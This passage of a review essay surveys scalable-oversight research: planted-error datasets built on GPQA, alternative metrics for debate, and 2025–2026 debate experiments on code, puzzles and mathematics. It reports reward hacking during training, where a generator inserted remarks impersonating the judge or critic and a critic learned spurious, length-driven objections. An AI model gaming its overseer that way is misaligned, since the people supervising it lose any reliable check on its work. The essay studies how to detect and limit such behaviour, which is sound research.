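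Researchers can test models on some mathematics without an answer key. Epoch AI has assembled 68 open problems for which models must write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A persuasive but flawed proof will fail the check, but the test still depends on translating each problem into Lean correctly. Epoch AI had AI translate 18 of the problems and warns that errors may remain. No such checker exists for most of GPQA, where the right answer may depend on which hydrogen atom a bulky base can reach.

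## 2025: datasets built for supervision research

GPQA supplies questions and answers, but a supervision experiment also needs flawed work for the judge to catch. Models used to supply it by getting questions wrong, but they now rarely do, and an apparent mistake may instead be a fault in the benchmark. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited six physics benchmarks and found that faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases that experts examined. The most direct remedy is to plant mistakes and have experts record where they are, as Recchia and colleagues did in 2025. Other projects from that year kept existing question sets and changed what researchers measure or what they ask of experts.

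### From choosing an answer to finding the flaw

In the 2024 experiments on GPQA, a judge earned a point for picking the right answer, whatever the reason. Suppose the historian in the chemistry example reads a solution that argues for B. A critic could object, correctly, that the base is too bulky to reach the inner hydrogen, or, incorrectly, that potassium tert-butoxide is a weak base. The historian rejects B and gets the point in both cases, but only the first objection identifies the solution's mistake.

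Recchia and colleagues built the FindTheFlaws datasets so that experimenters could tell these cases apart. The datasets pair questions with full written solutions and label each solution, or each sentence of it, as correct or flawed. Most of the flawed solutions also have a note that locates or describes the error.

Such notes become more useful as questions get harder. If judges do worse after debates on hard questions, they may be struggling to follow the arguments. More worryingly, debaters on both sides may have turned to objections that sound good but are false, because arguing for the truth no longer helps them much. Training on the judges' verdicts would then reward false objections. Accuracy could fall by the same amount in either case, but experimenters who know where the real flaw is can check whether the debaters pointed to it.

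| Dataset | Material | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions in mathematics, science, engineering and finance | GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own wrong answers to 255 of them |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs that it then failed to find |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers to each question |
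| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 GPQA questions | GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions and specialists revised most of them |

Every error in the medical set is one the model made on its own, but the answer key is again a problem. Although the clinicians could use the web and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, each of them agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 questions as unreliable because neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. Partway through, they told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set, after which one clinician's agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. As with Humanity's Last Exam, choosing questions because a model fails them probably also selects questions with doubtful keys.

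### Planted errors in GPQA

GPQA Diamond Plus leaves out the seven disputed questions. Each of the remaining 191 has two step-by-step solutions, one leading to the official answer and one to a wrong answer. GPT-4 drafted both, basing the first on the question writer's explanation. The specialists then revised or rewrote 45 of the solutions leading to the official answer.

The specialists put far more work into the flawed solutions. Recchia and colleagues asked for errors subtle enough to fool someone with little scientific training, even if that person searched the web and checked the calculations. Each solution also needed a clear first error that other specialists would agree on. The specialists changed 165 drafts and accepted 33, including those for seven questions that were later dropped.

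In 19 cases the researchers also changed the answer options, most often because a specialist could not otherwise build a convincing case. In debates on the original GPQA, a debater assigned a wrong option that even a specialist can't make plausible will probably lose, which would inflate the judge's success rate.

Planting errors gives experimenters flawed solutions to test judges on, even when a model answers every Diamond question correctly. If a judge catches 70% of the 191 flawed solutions, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points either way, far narrower than it would be with only seven natural mistakes.

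Planted errors may not resemble the errors that models make. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that deceptive models, or models trained in debate, may make different kinds of errors. Planted errors also test judges' ability to catch deliberate deception more than honest mistakes, as does the false side of an assigned-side debate, so GPQA Diamond Plus can't replace open-choice experiments.

The flawed solutions may also differ from the sound ones in style. Specialists edited 83% of the flawed solutions but only 24% of the sound ones, so a model trained on the dataset might learn to recognise a chemist's prose instead of a chemical error. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) gives a similar warning about its critiques, which experts rated by hand. The good and bad critiques differ in ways that a model could probably exploit without understanding the arguments. People who judge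 a few dozen solutions without feedback are less likely to learn such patterns.

### How well models found the errors

Recchia and colleagues tested models on two tasks. In the match task, the model reads a solution and labels it correct or flawed. In the error-grading task, the model reads a flawed solution and has to identify the same error as the expert. Another model decides whether the two descriptions agree.

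They report the match task as an F1 score, which combines how many sound solutions a model passes with how many of the solutions it passes are really sound. GPQA Diamond Plus has equal numbers of sound and flawed solutions. If a model passes a share a of the sound ones and a share b of the flawed ones, then

F1 = 2a / (1 + a + b).

The best model scored 0.80, which is less impressive than it looks because a model that passes every solution scores 0.67. A model could score 0.80 by passing 80% of the sound solutions and 20% of the flawed ones, or by passing 90% and 35%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a supervisor.

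| Dataset | Match (F1), best model | Match (F1), experts | Error-grading, best model | Error-grading, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.80 | – | 69% | 79% (o3 with both solutions) |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | – | 87% | 91% (o3 with both solutions) |
| Python650, arguments about the code | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
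| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

GPQA Diamond Plus had no human baseline. As a substitute, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 both solutions, told it which was flawed, and asked for the first error. Even then, its answer matched the specialist's only 79% of the time. Much of the remaining 21% is probably disagreement about where an error begins, a problem that Yeadon and colleagues' physicists and AI reviewers also had. The best model's 69% is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it seems, and the confidence intervals for the 69% and 79% figures overlap.

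The medical baseline also calls for some caution because it comes from individual clinicians, while the labels are based on agreement between clinicians and the exam's official answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that a panel might have done better.

On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but it was worse at naming the error. An experiment that recorded only verdicts would have missed this difference. The hardest task used arguments about computer code that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The best model found the problem in 40% of them, and the experts found it in 26%.

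In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Lojban was the only subject in which every tested model fell well below the experts. Lojban is a constructed language with a strict, logical grammar. The gap probably arose because Lojban has few speakers, and therefore little text for models to learn from, while the main reviewer had used it since 2009 and had chaired the committee that defines it. In a later version, Recchia and colleagues added o3, released in April 2025, and found that it roughly matched the expert baseline on both tasks. The other models were still significantly worse. The best models of late 2026 can probably match the experts too, since o3 is more than a year and a half old.

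Lojban questions were easy to produce. A program generated random sentences, a parser confirmed that they were grammatical, and the wrong option was a scrambled version of the correct sentence. The second reviewer still objected to 18 of the 48 questions, because Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking certain rules makes a sentence ungrammatical.

Recchia and colleagues concede that models already match or beat their conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets. They still consider these datasets, like saturated datasets in general, useful for experiments with weaker judges. The locations of the errors are known, but experimenters have to find judges who can't spot the errors alone, which for GPQA Diamond Plus increasingly means using human judges.

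### Measuring whether honesty pays

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of a supervision protocol's success. It describes a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer freely and the judge always believes it. The judge is then right as often as the model, even though no supervision takes place.

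Their alternative is to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Experimenters run each question twice. In the first run the model argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability p₁. In the second run it argues for the false answer, to which the judge gives a probability p₂. Then

agent score difference = log p₁ − log p₂.

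Suppose the historian gives A, the correct answer, a probability of 0.8 after a consultant argues for it, and gives B a probability of 0.6 after a consultant argues for B. The difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Honesty has only a small advantage because the historian also tends to believe the case for the false answer. If the two probabilities were swapped, the difference would be −0.29, and training on the historian's verdicts would favour lying. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge always believes the consultant.

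Now suppose the historian reads a debate and gives A a probability of 0.7. Every debate includes both sides, so the debater arguing for A earns log 0.7 and the one arguing for B earns log 0.3, a difference of 0.85. The historian is less sure of the right answer than after hearing an honest consultant, but the model's incentive to be honest is almost three times as strong.

This example also shows why Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think earlier debate experiments don't carry over to other protocols. If two identical debaters write simultaneously, the judge reads the same exchange whichever debater the experimenters are scoring. The two probabilities then add up to 1, and judge accuracy measures much the same thing as the agent score difference. In consultancy the two probabilities can vary separately, and accuracy depends on how often the consultant tells the truth, which the experimenters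 determine when they assign sides or let the model choose. Debate's lead over assigned-side consultancy mostly shows that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time. Sudhir and colleagues consider this worth knowing, but it doesn't help rank debate against a third protocol.

They tried their measure on 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The debaters and consultants were stronger models, some with a calculator that the judge lacked. To avoid infinite scores, they used squared errors instead of logarithms, so the maximum score is 2.

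| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

These scores can be converted back into probabilities for the judge alone and for debate. The judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 81% alone and about 85% after debate, a modest gain on problems it could mostly solve without help.

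Consultancy did surprisingly badly, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. However, consultants were also told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, while models in the debate and one-argument protocols were asked for a plausible reading of the question that would make the assigned answer right. This difference in instructions might explain some of the gap.

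The agent score difference suits a saturated test well because experimenters assign both sides of every question. If they ran each question both ways and asked judges for probabilities, as Michael and colleagues did, they could calculate it from GPQA consultancies that would otherwise yield only an accuracy figure.

The measure still requires a correct answer key and a judge who doesn't know the answers. It also assumes that models can imitate a dishonest system when told to, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge. If a model lies as clumsily as Kenton and colleagues' Gemini did at first, the judge will rarely believe the false case, and honesty will appear to have a larger advantage than it would over skilled lying. An average can also hide a few questions on which lying works better than honesty, so Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases too.

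### Experts who can only rule answers out

FindTheFlaws and the agent score difference both depend on someone knowing the right answers. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider problems that span too many fields for any single expert to solve. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's illness but still be certain that it isn't heart disease.

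Their method needs questions in which each of the K options belongs to a different field. For each question, the researchers pick one option at random and ask a specialist in that field whether it is the answer. If the specialist says yes, they have the right answer. More often the specialist says no, which rules out one option.

A model that gives the right answer never picks the option that the specialist ruled out. A model that gives a wrong answer picks it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the specialist was chosen at random. If q is the share of these questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy can therefore be estimated as

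accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If specialists rule out one option on each of 300 four-option questions, and the model picks the ruled-out option 15 times, then q is 0.95 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. That means the model made about 45 mistakes, but the researchers can identify only 15 of them.

This indirect evidence is less precise than a full answer key. To match the precision of n ordinary answers when the model's accuracy is A, the researchers need

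n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

ruled-out options. With four options and 85% accuracy, that is about 3.4 times as many. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues validated the estimate on GPQA, MMLU-Pro, the medical exam set MedQA and a multiple-choice version of the mathematics set MATH. They also used EDINET-Bench, in which a model assigns Japanese financial reports to industries, and Medical Abstracts, in which it sorts research summaries by type of disease. On GPQA, 120 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 59% for GPT-5 nano, almost exactly its score on the full answer key. The close match was partly luck, since the standard deviation was about nine points. Combining ruled-out options with some ordinary answers generally gave steadier estimates.

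However, Yin and colleagues used no specialists and generated the ruled-out options from the existing answer keys. Their tests therefore confirm the algebra and show how noisy the estimates are, but they don't measure how reliably specialists can rule out options. GPQA would be poorly suited to measuring this, because the options on a question usually belong to the same field. In the chemistry example, an expert who can rule out B has already answered the question.

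Specialists' mistakes would matter more here than mistakes in an ordinary answer key, because the formula multiplies them. If a model is right on 96% of four-option questions, and 2% of the ruled-out options are actually correct, the estimate falls to about 90%. With 2% of the answers wrong in an ordinary key, the model would still score about 94%. Yin and colleagues name biased and uncertain experts as problems to address in future versions.

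Ruled-out options also served as feedback for programs that search for better ways to combine model calls. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and medical abstracts, which suggests that this kind of feedback can guide improvement as well as measure it.

The method helps provide an answer key for questions that no available expert can answer, the one thing a supervision experiment needs that planted errors can't supply. It estimates how often a model is right overall, but it doesn't help a judge decide whether a particular answer is right unless the model picks the ruled-out option. An experiment on debate or sandwiching would still need a way to score individual verdicts.

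### How wide a gap debate can bridge

Researchers who test supervision on older or weaker models need a way to predict how well it will work on stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the chance that oversight succeeds depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees.

Engels and colleagues measured a model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In their debate experiment, 13 models served as both debaters and judges. The debates lasted three rounds and covered 20 questions from each of four sets: QuALITY, a set about common misconceptions, one about Wikipedia passages and one of artificial logic problems. The researchers used the verdicts to calculate separate ratings for each model as a judge and as a debater.

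Models with higher general ratings were better judges on three of the four sets. Debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat, which makes sense because stronger debaters give the judge both a better case for the wrong answer and a better rebuttal. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests that a good judge might cope with very persuasive debaters.

Their estimate for a large gap is much less encouraging. With a difference of 400 rating points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time, they put debate's success rate at 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who tosses a coin. That estimate even allows for supervision in stages, where each supervised model goes on to supervise a slightly stronger one.

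But no two models in the experiment were 400 points apart. Their general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the figure comes from extending fitted lines beyond the data. The lines also suggest that accuracy depends more on the judge's ability than on the debaters'. If that holds, using stronger debaters should change accuracy little, while using a weaker judge should bring it close to chance.

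The ratings count only verdicts given after a debate, so they mix what a judge learned from the arguments with what it already knew. On questions about common misconceptions, a stronger judge may do better because it knows more of the answers. The QuALITY result is better evidence because the judge could not see the story. But every judge on that set faced the same 20 questions, so a few unusual questions could affect all the ratings.

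Engels and colleagues did not use GPQA, but their analysis would work on it if debaters were assigned sides, and it would benefit from having 198 questions instead of 20. Researchers could have models from several generations debate before the same weak judges, then compare each judge's accuracy with its accuracy when answering directly. This would help show whether results from old models hold for new ones, though suitable model judges would be as hard to find as before.

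## 2026: debate moves to code, puzzles and mathematics

GPQA still works for experiments that use planted errors, assigned sides or older models. Researchers who want to study a strong model's own mistakes need tasks it still fails. In 2026 several teams looked for such tasks in programming, visual puzzles and competition mathematics.

### Four ways to make a test harder

GPQA and similar tests share four features: the tasks are text-only, people can finish them within hours, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts do better than AI. Epoch AI recommends dropping at least one of the four. The advice is for people who measure models, and dropping each feature would change a supervision experiment in a different way.

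Models would make plenty of mistakes if the questions included images. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models got about 40% right, whereas people seem able to do the task in well under half an hour. A human judge would not need the models' help with such a task, so a test of supervision would have to use a judge model that reads images even worse than the debaters do.

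Longer tasks, such as writing a C compiler as good as the ones programmers already use, are closer to the work people will want to supervise. A debate might be valuable here just by pointing the judge to the right page of a very long record. But each task costs so much to run and review that an experiment would include very few.

If the answers are hard to grade, there is no answer key, and experimenters need an expensive panel of experts, as in the original sandwiching design. Epoch AI suggests using judgements that people already make for other reasons. In 2025, for example, the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Supervision researchers could use such marks to test whether a non-expert, helped by a model, can predict them.

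Tasks that no expert can do come closest to the situation scalable oversight is meant for. Experimenters can use them when a program can check the answer, as with some open problems in mathematics, but such problems are scarce. The experimenters would also have to withhold the program from the judge and use it only for scoring, because a judge who could run it wouldn't need the debate.

In 2026, debate researchers mostly avoided all four options. They kept to short written tasks that a program could grade and looked for the hardest ones left.

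### Choosing among the remaining tests

Elasky and colleagues went through many question sets before their experiment. Their June 2026 post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, names several they rejected. Their models had already saturated three sets of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic, Knights and Knaves, and the first version of ARC-AGI) and the programming test HumanEval+. The programming sets BigCodeBench and APPS and the mathematics set Omni-MATH had too many wrong labels.

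Elasky and colleagues settled on CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2. CodeContests+ consists of programming competition problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. They sampled 1,000 problems and could use 976. In ARC-AGI-2, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Only an exact match counts. They used 120 of these puzzles.

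Wrong labels can badly distort an experiment of this kind, as an earlier trial on BigCodeBench shows. After a debate, judges accepted 90% of the answers labelled wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The main cause was faulty tests. One task asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test accepts only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge accepted them, and this counted as a failure of supervision. When Elasky and colleagues had models review the debates alongside the tasks and tests, the models flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. The debates helped because a disagreement between two careful debaters often pointed to an ambiguous task.

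### Five pairings of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues used their open-choice protocol, in which the critic may agree with the proposer, and had a weaker judge decide whether the proposer's answer was correct. They compared this protocol with open consultancy. The debaters and the judge always came from the same developer.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right answers and another for wrong ones. Macro-F1 penalises a judge who accepts every answer. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

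| Task | Debaters (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 points |
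| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 points |

In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The proposers had chosen these wrong answers themselves. A supervisor needs this kind of improvement. The two null results don't rule out a small benefit, because the experiment could easily have missed a gain smaller than three to five points.

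About half of the first pairing's gain came from the wording of the judge's instructions. Under the original prompt, the judge had to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own example. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better after consultancy and about the same after debate, so the gain fell to 7.3 points.

A commenter on the post, apparently Julian Michael of the NYU group, objected to macro-F1 because a protocol could score higher just by making judges accept fewer answers. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, and one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Elasky's team calculated that this effect could explain about one point of the 14 in the first pairing, and found that the gains were also significant on a measure that gives every random judge a score of zero. In plain accuracy, the three gains are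 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points, still much larger than earlier gains from debate on similar questions.

### Whether the judge checks the critic

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them.

Debate can fail even when checking is easier than solving. Every model in the experiment was better at judging answers than at producing them, including the models in the two pairings where debate failed. In those pairings, however, the critic judged answers no better than the judge did alone, so it could not help the judge. The judges also did less checking of their own when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done some checking of its own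 in 82% after consultancy and in 31% after debate. In the pairings that gained from debate, the figure after debate was at least 91%.

The comparison can't show which condition matters, because there are only five pairings and both conditions fail in the same two. A further test gives better evidence that the first one does. Elasky and colleagues took the transcripts from the first pairing and replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. Macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while after debate it stayed at about 0.84. The gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3.3, so the better judge needed the critic much less.

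The evidence on the second condition is less reassuring than the checking rates suggest. In the successful pairings, judges who had seen the critic's claims scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. They may have tested those claims and found them sound, or they may just have adopted the critic's verdict. According to the June post, the judges were probably mostly rubber-stamping. In the first pairing, the judge's recall (the share of answers of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is presumably because critics go wrong on harder questions, but a judge that checks nearly every question itself should resist a mistaken critic more often than this.

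How much this matters depends on the critic's goal. Here the critic was free to agree with the proposer and had no particular incentive to mislead anyone. The same commenter said the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and argued that research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case. Elasky's team agreed that their debates were not adversarial and said they also want to test critics that gain when the proposer loses. The objection seems to me only partly right, since a good grader is worth having. But it does limit the result, because a judge who adopts a capable critic's verdict helps to grade the proposer's work while the critic goes unsupervised.

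Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The protocol can therefore skip the rebuttals and use less computation. But these experiments gained little from the extra turns that give debate its power in Irving and colleagues' theory.

### Mathematics and the judge who sees only the answer

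Elasky and colleagues at first left mathematics out because the reasoning in a debate could be a poor guide to whether the graded answer was correct. In one pilot debate, about handing out candies to 25 students, the proposer answered 300, which differs from the official answer, but the critic declared the derivation "logically sound". In another, the proposer's answer was right, but the critic had accepted the step the whole argument depended on without properly checking it.

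They added mathematics after all in June, using three sets of olympiad-style problems, one of which had heavily corrected labels. The table gives macro-F1 on the 720 to 745 questions that each pairing completed.

| Debaters and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

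Debate gained 15, 6 and 3 points over consultancy. Compared with a judge who saw only the answer, it gained 5 points in the first pairing, made no difference in the second and lost 5 in the third. Hearing the proposer's defence had made judges much more inclined to accept wrong answers, and debate mostly reversed that effect. The post counts the first two pairings as successes for debate, which is true only in comparison with consultancy. The three successful pairings on code and puzzles are considerably stronger results, because debate also beat the judge who saw only the answer, by 15 to 19 points.

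### Training against a judge that can be fooled

All these experiments used fixed models. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues asked what happens when a judge's verdicts become the reward for training. The usual problem is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of improving at the task.

The model in training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. One model played both the generator, which solved the problem, and the critic, which attacked the solution. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each exchange. If a share r of them favoured the generator, the generator's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r.

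To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the wrong and right solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a random one about 0. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61. If the generator then learns to be more persuasive, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. The average reward has gone up from 72% to 96%, the generator has learned no mathematics, and the MCC has fallen to 0.20.

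Something like this happened when Kenton and colleagues trained the generator without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or the absent critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

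With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the generator's accuracy held near its peak. The peaks themselves were only about two points apart, and debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The steadiness is worth more than the two points. On a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment. The two points are also less certain than the reported 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, that figure treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

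### The critic's word limit

The experiment worked only because the critic had to be brief. In preliminary runs without a limit, its criticisms grew longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues' summary. They fixed this by penalising criticisms longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The critic's private reasoning still had no length limit.

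A hundred words are enough to point out that a base is too bulky, but they may be too few to explain a subtle mistake to a judge who lacks the background, and those judges need debate most. Kenton and colleagues regard the word limit as a stopgap and expect critics to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. In most runs it was told to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded when the generator lost, and by late in training it hardly ever conceded. It quibbled over wording and wrote in bold and capital letters. The team accepts this because users would only ever see the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. This role is very different from that of Elasky and colleagues' critic, and accuracy rose anyway, which partly answers the complaint that the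 2026 experiments had no real adversary.

It remains unclear whether the critic needs to be trained. Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than no critic. Gould and colleagues imitated training by sampling many answers and criticisms and keeping those the judge preferred. They found that adding a critic helped, but optimising it added almost nothing. Their main experiment covered only 28 questions, and on two of its three task sets an unoptimised critic and rebuttal already brought the proposer close to saturation, which may have left no room for a better critic to improve the results.

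Training also needs a large question set. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the generator learned more quickly to please the judge and was less accurate on new problems. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, while mathematical skill has to be learned more or less topic by topic. A set as small as GPQA Diamond would presumably make the problem worse.

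### Weakening a model on purpose

Kenton and colleagues stress that their task was hard enough for an ordinary model. Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen3-30B model, whose reasoning was limited to 768 tokens, on the competition problems in MATH. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the token limit to saturation, but cost may also have been a motive, since short responses make training much cheaper. Gould and colleagues, for example, say they switched off their debaters' reasoning to save money. Sampling the debates still cost about $500 per question.

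A handicapped model makes mistakes that it would correct with more thinking. On the chemistry question, a model cut off early might answer B because the textbook rule comes up first. With more time, it would consider the bulky base and correct itself. A judge may catch that error, but the supervisor of an unrestricted model would never see it. The errors that matter for supervision are those the model still makes after thinking as much as it can.

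A handicap can also make debate look worse than it is. With reasoning switched off, Gould and colleagues' critic began listing flaws before it had found any. It would raise an objection, find it was wrong, and try another. By the time it found a real flaw, the judge had little reason to believe it.

To check how their handicap on the proposer affected the results, Gould and colleagues compared debate with letting the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on programming problems and the older ARC-AGI puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on formal proofs. Anyone who tests supervision on a restricted model should run this comparison, since otherwise they may credit debate with fixing errors that the model would have fixed alone.

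Two alternatives seem fairer. One is to keep only questions that are hard for a model. Gould and colleagues chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in more than 5% but at most 60% of its attempts, which works as long as the labels are good. The other is to start from a less developed model, as Kenton and colleagues did. Their generator was from an older generation and had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning used in the experiment. It made mistakes because it lacked skills that training could teach. But calling the task unsaturated without naming the model is a stretch. By late 2026 the best model misses one problem out of 41 in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and it would have little difficulty with problems for talented school students.

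Weakening the judge is easier to defend, because it tests how the value of debate depends on the judge's strength. When Kenton and colleagues did this, letting the generator answer the critic kept the judge more accurate and led to better solutions. The generator's answer had made no difference with the normal judge.

### How long the new tasks will last

ARC-AGI-2 is already running out of puzzles that the strongest models get wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 45 of Elasky and colleagues' 120 puzzles wrong. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that, as of 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on a separate, partly private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. At that rate, it would get only 11 or 12 of the 120 wrong, and developers have since released stronger models.

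The puzzles were never suited to human judges, because they require no specialist knowledge and an attentive person can test a proposed rule on the example grids. People do find them hard to solve. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates from the test's technical report that the average participant solved at most 53% of them.

Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts the model in an unfamiliar game-like environment where it has to discover the rules by acting. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, both models score below 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, according to The Decoder, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. That leaves more room for improvement than ARC-AGI-2 does, but scores rose from almost nothing to 30% within a few model releases, so the test may not stay hard for long. A judge would also have to follow a long series of moves instead of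 inspecting a single grid, which is Epoch AI's second option with all its drawbacks.

CodeContests+ should remain useful for longer than the ARC-AGI-2 set, mainly because it is bigger. Researchers need 95 mistakes to tell a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%. The ARC-AGI-2 set did not supply that many even at the start, but 976 CodeContests+ problems will until a model solves more than 90% of them. The best debater that Elasky and colleagues tried on CodeContests+ scored 74%, but it was an open model of moderate size, and the strongest models presumably do much better. Researchers can also draw more than 1,000 problems from CodeContests+ if they need to. Its weakness is that the problems come from public competitions, so models may have seen solutions to them during training.

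Kenton and colleagues' mathematics problems are private to Google DeepMind. This protects the problems from leaks but prevents other teams from repeating the experiment on them.

A task remains useful for supervision experiments only while the debaters fall short of a perfect score on it and are much more capable than the judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in their first pairing, most of debate's advantage disappeared, even though the proposer made exactly as many mistakes as before.

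### From checkable tasks to expert judgement

Researchers call code and mathematics checkable, which may mean either that the experimenters can check the answer, using hidden tests or a key, or that the judge can check the arguments, by tracing a program or redoing a sum. GPQA is checkable only in the first sense. It has an answer key, but a judge who is a historian, for example, can't work out which hydrogen atom a bulky base will reach.

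A programming critic can name an input on which the program fails, and a puzzle critic can point to an example grid that contradicts the proposed rule. The judge can check either one. On most chemistry questions, the critic can only make another claim about chemistry, and the judge has to decide whom to believe. That would violate Elasky and colleagues' second condition however good the critic was. It is also consistent with the lack of improvement from debate on ordinary GPQA in 2024.

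Nor does it follow that a judge checks what it could check. Gould and colleagues describe a problem about a random walk on a small network with N arms, each M points long. The walk starts at the centre, and the question is how many steps it takes on average to visit every point. The proposer's program used the formula

N·M·(N·M + N − 1).

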